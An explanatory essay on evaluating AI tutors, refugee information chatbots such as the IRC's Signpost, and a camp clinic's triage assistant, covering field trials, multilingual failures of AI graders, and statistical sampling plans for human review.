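An AI tutor can harm learning even when its records look excellent. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) showed this in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised on their own, some with ordinary ChatGPT, and some with a version that gave hints and held back the answer. All then took a test without a chatbot. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* compares the results of both chatbot groups with those of the pupils who had practised alone.

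| | Practice problems solved | Test without the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Version that gave hints | 127% more | No different |

A school that looked only at the practice records would have concluded that both chatbots worked, and that the one that gave hints worked very well. Pupils with ordinary ChatGPT had apparently let it do the thinking. The hints prevented this harm, but pupils who got them learned no more than they would have on their own.

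This early evidence comes from one school, four sessions and a model that is now three years old. The African trials show that the harm is not inevitable. In Sierra Leone and Edo, pupils took the final tests on paper, so the chatbot cannot have supplied the answers. Those programmes also ran for weeks, and teachers planned or guided each lesson. Any of these differences may explain the better results.

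A trial in the United States was less encouraging. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Pupils in remedial mathematics sessions used Khan Academy, an online course, and its AI tutor Khanmigo, which coached them without giving answers. *One Click Away* estimates the gain at 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, about what Khan Academy achieves without AI. Pupils seldom used the tutor and rarely discussed mathematics with it in any depth.

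In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan emphasises a gain of 0.14 SD, which is the estimate for a full year of active participation. A school that introduces the tool cannot count on every pupil participating that much. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for a keen pupil who wants to use it well, but that most pupils don't use it that way. LA School Report describes the same problem in another programme, where pupils were supposed to complete two half-hour sessions with an AI tutor but averaged two minutes a week in one district and five in another.

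### Testing pupils without the tool

The simplest way to find out what pupils have learned is to test them on paper without the tablets. If a class got 90% of the tutor's exercises on decimals right but only 45% of similar questions on paper a week later, the tutor's records would include only the first score.

Some decline is normal, because pupils forget and no longer get hints. A school with two similar classes can allow for this by swapping topics. One class learns fractions with the tutor and decimals without it, and the other does the reverse. Both then take the same paper test. Suppose they score as follows:

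| | Fractions | Decimals |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | 60% (with tutor) | 50% (without) |
| Class B | 64% (without) | 44% (with tutor) |

On each topic, the class with the tutor scored lower, by 4 points in fractions and 6 in decimals. Class A did better on fractions than on decimals, but that may not be because of the tutor, since both classes found fractions easier. Two classes and two topics are weak evidence, because a few bad days could produce gaps this size. If the class with the tutor kept scoring lower over a whole term, the school would have good reason to stop and ask for help.

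A facilitator can run this test without knowing the mathematics. A teacher elsewhere writes multiple-choice questions and an answer key, and picks wrong options that reveal particular misunderstandings. If most of a class answers that 0.35 is larger than 0.4, the facilitator can report that result even if she would have made the same mistake. The teacher can't tell from the results whether the tutor explained decimals badly or the pupils couldn't read its explanations. But the teacher can start with the conversations about decimals, which is a much better use of an hour than reading conversations at random.

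## Chatbots for refugees and the AI that grades them

An aid agency can't give refugees a paper test, as a school can with pupils, to find out whether an AI has misled them. If a chatbot gives a refugee the wrong deadline for appealing against a rejected asylum claim, she may find out only after the real one has passed, and the agency may never hear of it. The agency therefore has to judge the chatbot's answers directly, which takes people who know the local law and services and can read the refugee's language. Signpost, an information service of the International Rescue Committee (IRC), first had staff do this and then planned to hand much of the scoring to another AI.

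### How Signpost drafts an answer

Signpost started in 2015, when many refugees were arriving in Greece and Italy without knowing their rights or where to find help. People write to it on Facebook or WhatsApp, and staff called moderators reply. Andre Heller, who led the project, says it has provided 500,000 one-to-one consultations.

In July 2023, Signpost (2023) told its country teams not to let a chatbot reply to refugees directly. It considered AI-generated information unsafe unless a moderator had read and verified it. In a later version of the guidance, Signpost said a chatbot could "potentially" reply directly, but only after adequate testing.

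Signpost's *A Non-Technical Explainer* describes an early version of its chatbot, using the example of Abbas, a man in Baghdad who asks on WhatsApp how to get a passport:

1. Software called a router works out what kind of help he wants, such as contact details or information about a service.
2. The chatbot searches almost 30,000 articles that Signpost has written and copies the passages closest in meaning to his question.
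3. It sends the question, the passages and 166 written rules to a large language model. One rule tells the model to answer only from the articles and otherwise to explain that it doesn't know.
4. The model writes a draft.
5. A second AI tool compares the draft with 58 more rules, one at a time, and rewrites or removes anything that breaks them.
6. The chatbot shows the answer with its sources.

Signpost has since moved to several cooperating models, according to Alternatives Humanitaires, a journal on aid work.

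Most of the 58 rules that Signpost quotes concern the AI's conduct. For example, it must not promote violence, and it must alert a person if someone talks of self-harm. A model can apply such rules without knowing anything about Iraq. But if the passport office moved last month and nobody updated the article, an answer with the old address would probably pass them all.

Accuracy therefore depends mainly on the people who maintain the articles. ABC News reports that local organisations vet the information. If each article needed a ten-minute check twice a year, 30,000 articles would take 10,000 hours a year, or about six full-time staff. That is far less work than checking every answer, but a conversation can still go wrong even when all the articles are right.

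### Correct information for the wrong person

The Refugee Solidarity Network, a nonprofit in New York, found this problem in a prototype chatbot for asylum seekers in Turkey. The chatbot drew on more than 120 questions and answers from an existing legal information website (Cole, 2024, *Navigating Humanitarian AI*). The network kept the material for Syrians separate from that for other nationalities because Turkish law treats the two groups differently.

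Cole asked the prototype what to do after a rejected asylum application. It correctly said that the applicant could appeal, but then described the procedure for people in administrative detention and gave a detention hotline, although the question had not mentioned detention. Cole judged the information correct but out of context, and thought a human expert would have explained the context more fully. The chatbot made this mistake while following a rule to stay within the vetted articles, so such a rule can't prevent it.

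The prototype performed worst in Somali and Sorani Kurdish. Its answers contained more grammatical errors, and it was less likely to respond properly when the articles didn't answer a question. Cole notes that poor translations of the articles may have contributed. If so, a better model alone would not solve the problem, and the agency would need someone fluent in each language to find the translation errors.

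This was a small, informal test using questions the researchers wrote themselves and models from 2023 or early 2024, so it doesn't establish an error rate for today's chatbots. But it shows why a reviewer needs to see the refugee's question and circumstances as well as the answer.

### The officers who objected to orders

In its published quality framework, Signpost scores chatbot answers in four categories.

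| Category | What a good answer does |
|---|---|
| Trauma-informed | Offers support in words that suit the person's tone and concern |
| Client-centred | Deals with the person's main concern in simple language |
| Safety | Avoids opinions and stereotypes, protects confidentiality and refers serious cases to an expert |
| Managing expectations | Is honest about what the chatbot and other organisations can do, and avoids giving orders |

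Signpost began with the first three. It added the fourth after its protection officers, who work to keep refugees safe from violence and exploitation, noticed that the chatbots used "directive language", meaning commands in an authoritative tone. Signpost wanted the chatbots to make suggestions instead, such as that contacting a certain organisation "would be a good first step".

Suppose a woman without residence papers writes that her employer has kept her wages, and the chatbot replies, "Report him to the police." She may do so because the advice comes from an aid agency, and the police may detain her. A protection officer would think of that danger, but a reviewer who checked only whether the police accept such reports would miss it.

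The officers' discovery is also a reason to keep people reading answers. They noticed a fault that Signpost had no category for, and an AI grader that scored only the original three categories could have kept missing it.

A camp clinic could not copy the new category unchanged. A pregnant woman with danger signs needs a clear instruction to come in today, and she could die if the chatbot only gently suggests it.

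Signpost considered a separate category for accuracy and relevance but left it out, because it decided that the four categories it chose covered some of the other possible measures. A kind, clear and modest answer with the wrong address could therefore score well unless the reviewer also checked the facts.

### Quality and speed in the pilots

In November 2024, Signpost was testing its chatbots in 11 languages in El Salvador, Kenya, Greece and Italy, according to The Star's *AI could help scale humanitarian responses* (2024). The International Rescue Committee has since reported pilots in eight countries. It says that the early systems met its quality standards about 75% of the time and raised staff productivity by nearly 70%, but that staff had to review answers before sharing them.

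So if 1,000 people each ask a question, about 250 drafts fall short. If moderators fix nine out of ten of these, 25 poor answers still go out, compared with 250 without moderators. The IRC does not say how many of the failures were factual errors, how many were problems of tone, or how many the moderators missed.

Working faster also limits how thoroughly moderators can check drafts. A moderator who used to spend six minutes on a question would now spend about three and a half. If the poor quarter of drafts still took six minutes each, the others would get less than three minutes. That is enough time to read a draft and open its source, but rarely enough to phone a clinic and ask whether it is still operating. Signpost could measure how well this review works by adding some drafts with known errors to the moderators' queue and stopping them before they reach anyone.

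*AI that Works for All* (2026), a report from data.org, one of the work's funders, names six of the pilot countries, the four above plus Mexico and Libya. It reports 9,202 people served and 99% uptime, but no error rates. The Engine Room (2023), a nonprofit that studied chatbots across the aid sector, had already found little information on the chatbots' successes and risks.

In some pilots, staff no longer read every answer. The IRC says that its AI agents support frontline staff and, "in some contexts", deal directly with users. In July 2026 the International Rescue Committee (2026) described Signpost's new AI tools as support for human moderators, but two months earlier it had launched Sarah, an AI career coach that chats with survivors of human trafficking (International Rescue Committee, 2026). The IRC does not appear to have published which Signpost pilots send answers without review,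 or what error rate it considers acceptable for those answers.

### Why an AI grader is tempting

Signpost estimates in its project plan that it serves 3% of the world's displaced people. The IRC aimed to reach half of them within three years, about 17 times as many. If the number of questions grew in proportion, reading every answer would take ten times as many moderators, even with each working 70% faster.

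Instead, aid funding shrank. Heller writes that in 2025 the United States dismantled USAID, its foreign aid agency, and European governments moved aid money to defence. The IRC merged Signpost's technology team with another.

Signpost's plan for 2025 included an automatic grader, listed as 15% complete, that would score a share of the answers and cut the time staff spent on evaluation by 80%. It also included a test of whether a chatbot was ready to answer people directly. Signpost does not appear to have published results for either project.

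An AI grader costs little per answer, can run at night and can score text in languages that no reviewer on the team reads. But then nobody on the team can tell whether those scores are right.

### The same rules in English and Farsi

Pakzad and Nissani, in *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, tested this weakness for Mozilla.ai, a company that develops open-source AI tools. They wrote 30 scenarios in English, mostly questions an asylum seeker might ask, and had a person check the Farsi translations. Three language models answered every scenario in both languages, giving 180 answers.

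Three AI graders then scored each answer against a written policy. The policy required, for example, that an answer acknowledge when procedures vary by region and recognise the risk of detention. Each grader scored every answer twice, once with the policy in English and once with it in Farsi. One of the researchers, who is fluent in Farsi and has experience of refugee issues, also scored the answers.

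FlowJudge, one of the graders, gave higher scores than the human reader. The table shows average scores from 1 (harmful) to 5 (safe), combining FlowJudge's results under both versions of the policy.

| Model that answered | Human, English | Human, Farsi | FlowJudge, English | FlowJudge, Farsi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.53 | 4.31 | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| GPT-4o | 3.93 | 3.66 | 4.36 | 4.60 |
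| Mistral Small | 4.10 | 3.55 | 4.53 | 4.74 |

The human reader found the Farsi answers worse than the English ones for all three models, while FlowJudge rated them better for two. An agency that relied on FlowJudge to choose a model or compare languages would conclude that Mistral Small served Farsi speakers especially well, even though the human reader found its Farsi answers the worst of all.

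Glider, another grader, was stricter than the human reader and much less consistent. When only the language of the policy changed, its score for the same answer moved by at least two points on a five-point scale in 78 of 180 cases (43%). FlowJudge's score moved that much in only three cases, but it gave nearly everything a high mark, so its consistency doesn't show that it graded the answers accurately.

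The remaining grader used GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, and gave only a pass or a fail. Its verdict changed with the policy's language for 15% of the answers, averaged over three runs. It failed 11 of Mistral Small's 30 English answers under the English policy and three under the Farsi one, while the human reader failed none.

The graders also gave reasons, some of which were false. Glider criticised an answer for misusing names and terms that did not appear in it. FlowJudge wrongly described another as discouraging medical help. GPT-5-nano sometimes failed to distinguish the refugee's question from the chatbot's answer. One grader treated a person as Syrian although the question did not mention nationality. The invented claims were more common when the policy or the conversation was in Farsi.

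The most dangerous error was in the answers to an Iranian in Milan who asked how many days he had to appeal the rejection of his asylum claim. The models gave figures of around 15 and 30 days, and their answers differed between English and Farsi. The graders could not look up the law, yet FlowJudge rated an answer factual and fully compliant. If the true limit was 15 days, a man who believed the longer figure could lose his right to appeal.

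The experiment used only 30 scenarios and one human reader, who was also one of the researchers. Pakzad and Nissani ran Glider and FlowJudge only once, so some of Glider's swings may be random rather than caused by language. Larger graders may do better. Still, the results are strong enough to rule out using a grader in a new language without first comparing its grades with those of a fluent human reader.

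Some of these faults can be fixed. Signpost could give its grader the article each answer is based on, much as MATRI's developers gave theirs the medical guidelines, so that it could check a deadline against a source. People could also score a sample of answers in every language and use those scores to correct the grader's average, but a corrected average can't justify sending a particular answer based only on the grader's score.

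### Whether an unchecked answer is better than none

Jeannie Annan, the IRC's chief research and innovation officer, told ABC News that the organisation wanted to address legitimate concerns without leaving displaced people behind. Advocates of lighter review can go further and argue that if moderators must read everything, most refugees will get no answer or will ask a general chatbot with less information about local services.

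Delay is a drawback of review. According to Signpost's plan, messages arrive in waves, often outside working hours, and moderators can't always reply at once, even in emergencies. But most people have other sources of information. Ukrainian refugees in Austria have exchanged practical advice in Telegram groups since 2022, according to Language on the Move's *Digital mutual aid among migrants, in the shadow of ChatGPT* (2026). Mixed Migration Centre's *SAMI* reports that many migrants in Colombia rely on Facebook and WhatsApp and make decisions based on outdated or unverified information. A chatbot with vetted articles might improve on the rumours in Colombia but add little for people who already have a good Telegram group.

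Refugees use general chatbots too. Pakzad and Nissani write that people often ask them sensitive questions they hesitate to ask a humanitarian chatbot. An agency's chatbot should know more than a general one about local services, such as which clinic in Nairobi treats refugees. But the IRC does not appear to have published a comparison of its chatbot's answers with a general chatbot's, so this advantage remains an assumption. People may also be less likely to double-check a wrong answer given in the name of an agency they trust.

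An invented example shows how the argument can succeed or fail. Suppose 1,000 people need to know an appeal deadline.

| | Know the right date | Believe a wrong date | Know that they don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Chatbot without review | 850 | 150 | 0 |
| Chatbot with a moderator | 950 | 50 | 0 |

The unreviewed chatbot gives 50 more people a wrong date. If everyone who believes a wrong date misses the deadline, the chatbot helps overall when more than one in ten of the 500 uncertain people would have missed it anyway, which is quite possible. So an unchecked answer can be better than none, but the moderator prevents another 100 mistakes. An agency that can afford moderators for questions about deadlines can't justify leaving them out by comparing the chatbot with having no chatbot.

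The agency also has to consider other uses for the money. In Greece, researchers randomly assigned 1,707 refugees and asylum seekers to an information website, personal WhatsApp chats with caseworkers, or neither. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Protecting Against Exploitation for Asylum Seekers and Refugees* reports that 50% of those offered the website used it, compared with 31% of those offered the chats. But those who used the chats were three times as likely as website users to recognise exploitation.

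If one website user in ten learned to recognise it, that would be 50 people for every 1,000 invited to the website, compared with about 93 for every 1,000 invited to the chats. The comparison is rough because the people who chose to chat may have been more motivated or in greater need. The researchers attribute the advantage to human contact and to advice on individual cases. A chatbot may provide some of that advice, but the trial did not test one.

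### Who carries the risk of an experiment

In *Nonhuman humanitarianism*, Madianou (2021) objects that refugees carry the risk of such deployments while companies and agencies gain publicity, data or savings. Her main example is Karim, a therapy chatbot that the American company X2AI launched for Syrian refugees in Lebanon in 2016. X2AI reportedly tried Karim on 60 Syrians, mostly men and boys. Karim was a simpler version of Tess, a chatbot that X2AI used to supplement human therapists, but refugees used Karim without a therapist.

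Madianou's comparison with Tess is a good reply to anyone who says Karim was better than nothing because Lebanon was short of therapists. People with war trauma may need a therapist in reserve even more than other users do, and X2AI could have arranged for one to step in during a pilot of 60 people despite the shortage.

She also tested a chatbot that the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, had tried out in the Kakuma and Kalobeyei camps in Kenya. On 2 December 2020 it told her that the next monthly food payment would arrive on 27 May. The chatbot may have been left over from a pilot, but it was still open to the public, and apparently nobody had corrected it.

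Her evidence is limited. She interviewed 45 people, including aid workers, donors and developers, but does not list refugees as a separate group. She does not document harm to a particular user of either chatbot. Both chatbots are much older than Signpost's, and a modern language model would handle many of the questions that the WFP's could not, though it would still repeat an old date if its articles contained one.

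The objection about risk is strongest where people can't refuse. A refugee can ignore a chatbot that recommends language classes, but if a chatbot is the only quick way to learn when food will arrive, she can hardly avoid it, so her use of it isn't free consent to an experiment. Cole adds that few people understand how these systems work or what may later happen to their data. An agency can reduce this problem by telling people that they are talking to a machine and always offering a person instead.

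There is a good case for letting a chatbot answer low-risk questions directly, such as those about opening hours, once an agency has tested it in the user's language. The case is weak for questions about deadlines, detention, violence or contact with the authorities, because a wrong answer can do lasting harm and a moderator can prevent much of that harm.

### How a refugee could report a harmful answer

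The WFP's chatbot worked only in English. When Madianou entered something it couldn't process, it displayed an apology and returned her to the menu. A Somali speaker in Kakuma who complained that it had given the wrong date for food distribution would probably have received the same response.

A working complaint line can also fail if nobody acts on the complaints. After Typhoon Haiyan struck the Philippines in 2013, aid agencies opened text-message lines for feedback. Madianou and colleagues found that agencies used the messages mainly to show donors that they were listening, and left many unanswered. Some people kept their criticism private out of gratitude for the aid. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a service is safe.

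Signpost has an advantage here because its moderators already talk with people on the same channels and in many languages. But in the early version, the router's option to ask for a person was not ready. Signpost does not appear to have published a complaint procedure for AI answers that specifies who must respond and how soon.

The IRC and Cole both ask who is responsible when an AI gives a refugee false information, but neither answers the question. The company that made the language model can't correct an article about a clinic in Kenya, and a moderator may lack the authority to switch the chatbot off. The agency that runs the chatbot can do both, and it can also warn others who received the same answer. It therefore needs to give one named person the duty and the power to act, and to require action within hours when someone reports danger.

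To make a report, the refugee should only have to send one word or a voice note in her own language. The system should save the conversation and the article the answer was based on, so she doesn't have to prove what the chatbot told her. The person who reads the report should be fluent in her language and have no say in whether she receives aid, and should tell her what has changed.

Many people will never report a wrong answer because they won't know it was wrong. Legal aid lawyers and clinic staff are more likely to see the consequences, so the agency should ask them regularly what they have noticed. For example, a lawyer who meets three clients with the same wrong deadline may have found an error in the chatbot.

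## A monitoring plan for one camp clinic and one camp school

An invented camp shows how much a few hours of expert time can achieve when people without medical or mathematical training do most of the checking. In the camp's clinic, an AI assistant makes 10,000 triage decisions a month, about patients who come in and about questions that community health workers send by phone. Of these cases, 200 are real emergencies. The assistant flags 1,000 cases, including 180 of the emergencies, and treats the other 20 as routine. Its recall is therefore 90%, but the clinic's staff don't know that. A clinician in another city can read 200 cases a month.

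The camp's school has 300 pupils in six classes. They practise mathematics with a tutor that runs on a language model, and facilitators lead the sessions.

### Where to spend 200 readings

If the clinician reads only flagged cases, she will never find a missed emergency, because all 20 are among the 9,000 unflagged cases. The nurse who examines the flagged patients can count the false alarms.

Reading 200 unflagged cases at random is better but still weak. The chance that they include at least one missed emergency is

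1 − (1 − 20/9,000)^200

or about 36%. In nearly two months out of three she would find nothing.

She can improve these odds by first picking out cases with a warning sign, such as a patient's return within three days. Suppose 5% of the unflagged cases, or 450, have such a sign and include 16 of the 20 missed emergencies. She randomly selects and reads 150 cases from this group and 50 from the other unflagged cases.

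| Unflagged cases | Total | Missed emergencies | Read | Found on average | Each one found counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a warning sign | 450 | 16 | 150 | 5.3 | 3 |
| Without a warning sign | 8,550 | 4 | 50 | 0.02 | 171 |

Her chance of finding at least one missed emergency is now over 99%. To estimate the total, she divides the number found in each group by the share she read of that group. She read a third of the cases with a warning sign, so finding five missed emergencies gives an estimate of 15 and finding six gives 18, close to the true 16. One month's estimate is still rough, because she could by chance find anywhere from about two to nine, which would give estimates from 6 to 27.

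The 50 other cases, which are chosen at random, are much harder to interpret. They will include a missed emergency in only about one month out of 40. When one appears, it counts as 171, and the clinic's estimate of recall falls from 92% to 49%. The weighted total is right on average over many months, but no manager should act on a single drop like this. The clinic should follow the warning-sign group month by month and add the random cases only once it has a year of them. Even if none of those 600 cases was a missed emergency, the group they were drawn from could still have up to about 43 missed emergencies a month.

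The plan keeps the 50 random cases, rather than having the clinician read 200 with warning signs, because they are the only cases in which the clinician might notice a type of mistake that nobody had thought of a sign for. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) shows that experts can label far fewer cases for the same accuracy if they concentrate on those where a model is unsure. But in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025), Li, Zrnic and Candès found that poor guidance can make targeted sampling worse than random sampling, as it did when they used a poorly trained model to help estimate a presidential candidate's approval rating. Their remedy is to mix the two kinds of sampling, in proportions that depend on how good the guidance is.

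### Choosing the warning signs

Hospitals already use warning signs, called triggers, to find diagnostic errors. Mahajan, White and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers*, searched the records of five American children's emergency departments for three triggers: a return visit that led to admission within ten days, a move to intensive care within 24 hours of admission, and death within 24 hours. Physicians quickly reviewed 2,937 records and set aside 95% as unlikely to contain an error. They read the other 151 in detail and found a missed chance to make the right diagnosis in 76. More than half of these missed chances had harmed the child.

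This two-step reading would also save time in a camp, though the physicians would have missed any error in a record they set aside too quickly. Some signs were more useful than others. The physicians found errors in 3.0% of the records with a return visit and in none of the 112 with a death. HealthDay's *Rules-Based Electronic Triggers Effectively ID Missed Opportunities in Diagnosis* reports that at American veterans' hospitals and clinics, 11% of sampled returns to the emergency department and 52% of the abnormal test results that nobody had followed up involved an error.

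In the invented clinic, 16 of the 450 cases with a warning sign are missed emergencies. That is 3.6%, a modest share by comparison. The size of the group is also plausible. *Clinical and diagnostic factors associated with 72-h unscheduled return*, a study of 30,170 urgent children's visits, found that 5.0% led to another visit within 72 hours. But *Characteristics and outcomes of patients with an unscheduled return visit* (Rintaari, Kimani and colleagues, 2021) found only 1.6% at a private hospital in Nairobi. At that rate the clinic would have 144 returns to read instead of 450, and would need other warning signs as well.

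The weakest assumption is that the signs cover 80% of the missed emergencies. The American studies can't support it, because reviewers read only records that had a sign. If the signs covered only 8 of the 20, the clinician would estimate about 8 and probably never learn of the other 12. In *Development and validation of trigger tools in primary care*, one team measured this by having clinicians read records with and without the sign, not knowing which were which. The team had first refined the sign by reading 20 records at a time and changing the definition after each round, which a camp could also do.

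A reasonable first list for the clinic would be:

- another visit or message within 72 hours
- a hospital stay or death within ten days
- a health worker who sent the patient to the clinic although the assistant had called the case routine
- a word such as "bleeding" or "fits" in a case that the assistant did not flag

The clinic can see the last of these signs the same day. If that sign repeatedly reveals missed emergencies, the clinic should immediately flag every case that shows it and accept the extra false alarms. Returns and hospital stays become visible only later, so the clinician should read about 50 cases every week instead of 200 at the end of the month, and phone the clinic immediately if a patient may still be in danger.

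She will also overlook some errors. A second clinician can reread 20 of her cases each month without seeing her verdicts. If he finds missed emergencies that she also overlooked, the estimates are too low.

### Calling patients back

Each month a local caller follows up by phone on 300 patients drawn at random from the unflagged cases. She calls a week after the assistant's decision and asks whether the patient has recovered, gone to hospital or died. These calls don't depend on anyone's choice of warning signs.

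Suppose she reaches 180 of the 300 and finds that nine of them (5%) got worse. The 120 she could not reach may differ. Some have no phone, some have left the camp, and some may be in hospital or dead. The rate for all 300 is 3% if none of the 120 got worse and 43% if all of them did. Adding more people to the call list would not narrow this range, since the same kinds of people would not answer.

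If community health workers visit 30 of the 120 patients the calls didn't reach, chosen at random, and find that six got worse, that is 20%, or about 24 of the 120. The estimate for all 300 patients then becomes 9 + 24 = 33, or 11%, more than twice the estimate from the calls alone. Penda's call centre reached only about 39% of its patients, so a correction like this could matter a great deal. A supervisor should repeat six of the visits, because similar home visits in Rwanda proved unreliable.

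Most people who got worse were not missed emergencies, so the clinician reads the records of the 15 found through calls and visits to decide which ones were. She keeps this count separate from the 150 warning-sign cases because the 15 patients entered the sample differently.

The caller should also find out what happened to flagged patients. *Lessons from the Frontier* (Djimeu Wouabe, Handigol and Vickers, 2025) describes a Kenyan chatbot for sexual and reproductive health that sent 1,119 referrals to a local clinic, but the project could not tell whether any user had gone. The camp clinic can avoid this by giving each referral a number and writing it in the register when the patient arrives. The caller then needs to phone only the patients whose numbers are missing from the register.

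### What AI graders in health care get right and wrong

A language model could score all the assistant's replies overnight. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies of such graders. In the 13 studies they compared on agreement with experts, the graders agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. These figures can overstate a grader's reliability. In one study, 80% agreement was equivalent to 0.59 on a scale that corrects for chance. In another, a grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%.

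*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), the study closest to a camp's needs, is less encouraging. It compared how five models and six clinicians scored answers to questions from Rwandan community health workers. The best grader, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus, matched the clinicians on four of 11 criteria, and a weighted combination of graders matched them on five. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much too lenient and GPT-5 much too harsh. Four of the five models moved further from the clinicians when the answers were in Kinyarwanda. None of the models detected any demographic bias, although the clinicians sometimes did.

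The models agreed with each other more than the clinicians did, but that doesn't show that the models were accurate. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, average agreement was 0.53 between two models, 0.32 between two clinicians, and 0.22 between a model and a clinician. The clinicians had faults too, such as a strong preference for answers written by other clinicians. Williams and colleagues gave the models simple instructions without Rwandan guidelines, so a model given those guidelines and fuller instructions might grade better. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports overall estimates close to those of physicians for the narrow task of judging answers to surgical patients' questions.

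For triage, the most worrying weakness concerns what a reply leaves out. The reply to the pregnant woman with a headache contained nothing false about headaches in general, but it failed because it didn't tell her to come in that day. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested graders on clinical notes with one planted error. The graders scored the faulty note below the correct one in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing, where 50% is chance.

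Rewording the instructions barely helped. Having the model list the facts in the conversation and then check the note for each one helped more. The better of two such methods caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of the correct ones. This is an improvement, but the method still misses most omissions. Williams and colleagues found graders less forgiving of missing information than of irrelevant information, which seems to conflict with this result. Fox and colleagues knew exactly what was missing from each note, so their test is the stronger evidence on whether a grader can spot a particular gap.

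A camp's grader should therefore answer closed questions, such as whether the patient mentioned a danger sign and whether the assistant told her to come in today. It should come from a different model family than the assistant, since related models can miss the same errors. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) presents a grader, trained on physicians' scores, that runs on a single powerful graphics processor. With its own processor, the agency could grade conversations without sending patients' words elsewhere. A regional office could house the processor more easily than a camp could.

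### Correcting the grader with expert labels

The clinic can use an imperfect grader if it measures the grader's error and corrects for it. After four months, the group without warning signs contains 34,200 cases, and the clinician has read 200 of them, chosen at random. For each one, she has recorded whether the assistant's reply was faulty, meaning that it contained wrong advice or left out something important. The grader has judged all 34,200 replies and marked 6% as faulty. In the clinician's 200 cases, the grader marked 5% as faulty and she marked 8%.

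The grader's rate in the sample is three percentage points too low, so the clinic adds three points to its overall figure:

6% + (8% − 5%) = 9%

This method is known as prediction-powered inference. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, give the general form:

estimate = grader's average over all cases + average of (expert's label − grader's label) in the expert-read sample

The result is higher than the clinician's own 8% because the grader found faults in a smaller share of the 200 sampled cases than of the whole group, so the sample was probably a little better than average. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that for yes-or-no labels the corrected estimate is right on average, however biased the grader is. This holds only if the expert reads a random sample, so the clinic can add the 150 warning-sign cases only if it weights every case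 by its chance of selection.

The clinician marked 16 replies as faulty and the grader marked 10. Whether the correction improves on the clinician's labels alone depends on how many of these replies they both marked.

| Replies that both marked as faulty | Margin of error, clinician alone | Margin of error, corrected grader |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | ±3.8 points | ±3.1 points |
| 2 | ±3.8 points | ±4.6 points |

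With eight replies in common, her 200 readings are worth about 300. The break-even point in this example is about six. If only two are in common, the grader mostly adds noise, and the clinic would do better to ignore it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, reports a similar case in which researchers using a crude model of deforestation needed 40 expert labels to reach a conclusion that 35 would have supported without the model.

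A later version of the method gives the grader less weight when it agrees poorly with the expert. But the clinic must estimate that weight from the same few expert labels, and can get it wrong. Mani and colleagues calculate that, for data that follow a bell curve, the method helps only if the correlation between grader and expert exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of expert labels, or 0.14 with 50 labels. Yes-or-no data behave somewhat differently, so the figure is only a guide.

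*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends collecting at least 30 expert labels and never using them to adjust the grader's instructions, because the grader would then look better on those cases than it is. It also recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 and advises against using a grader that scores below 0.2. With eight replies in common, the invented grader scores about 0.37, so it is borderline.

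The correction is necessary even when agreement is close. In Arawjo's simulations, the scores from a grader with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.81, which most researchers would consider excellent, could show a difference between two equally good systems 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. For example, a small, steady preference for longer answers can look like a real improvement across thousands of scores.

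In the study by Williams and colleagues, a clinician's assessment cost about 75 times as much as one by the most expensive grader. At that ratio, grading 34,200 replies costs as much as 456 expert readings, but here it adds the equivalent of only 100 readings. Grading a random 2,000 replies costs as much as 27 readings and adds the equivalent of about 70. The clinic should therefore grade a sample, unless it finds a much cheaper grader.

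Missed emergencies are too rare for the corrected grader to count. One disagreement in 200 cases would move the estimate by half a percentage point, or about 43 cases a month. But the grader can flag cases for the warning-sign group, where the clinician makes the decision.

### Quizzes, chats and a checklist for the school

The school's main danger is that pupils practise happily but learn little, as pupils using ordinary ChatGPT did in Turkey; it has no equivalent of a missed medical emergency. The school needs to check both the technology and its effect on pupils. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) observes that technology teams often overlook a tool's effect on people, while those who measure the effect may neglect the technology.

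**A monthly quiz without the tutor.** A mathematics teacher elsewhere writes a paper test of 20 multiple-choice questions, and facilitators give and mark it. The school reports the scores together with the number of enrolled pupils who did not take the test.

**A staggered start.** The school draws lots to decide which classes get the tutor first.

| Classes | Month 1 | Months 2–3 | Months 4–5 | From month 6 |
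|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | No tutor | Tutor | Tutor | Tutor |
| C and D | No tutor | No tutor | Tutor | Tutor |
| E and F | No tutor | No tutor | No tutor | Tutor |

For four months the school can compare classes that have the tutor with classes still waiting for it. A hard quiz lowers scores in both groups, so it doesn't distort the comparison. The Rwandan study of ePOCT+ had a similar staggered start, though the first health centres were not chosen at random.

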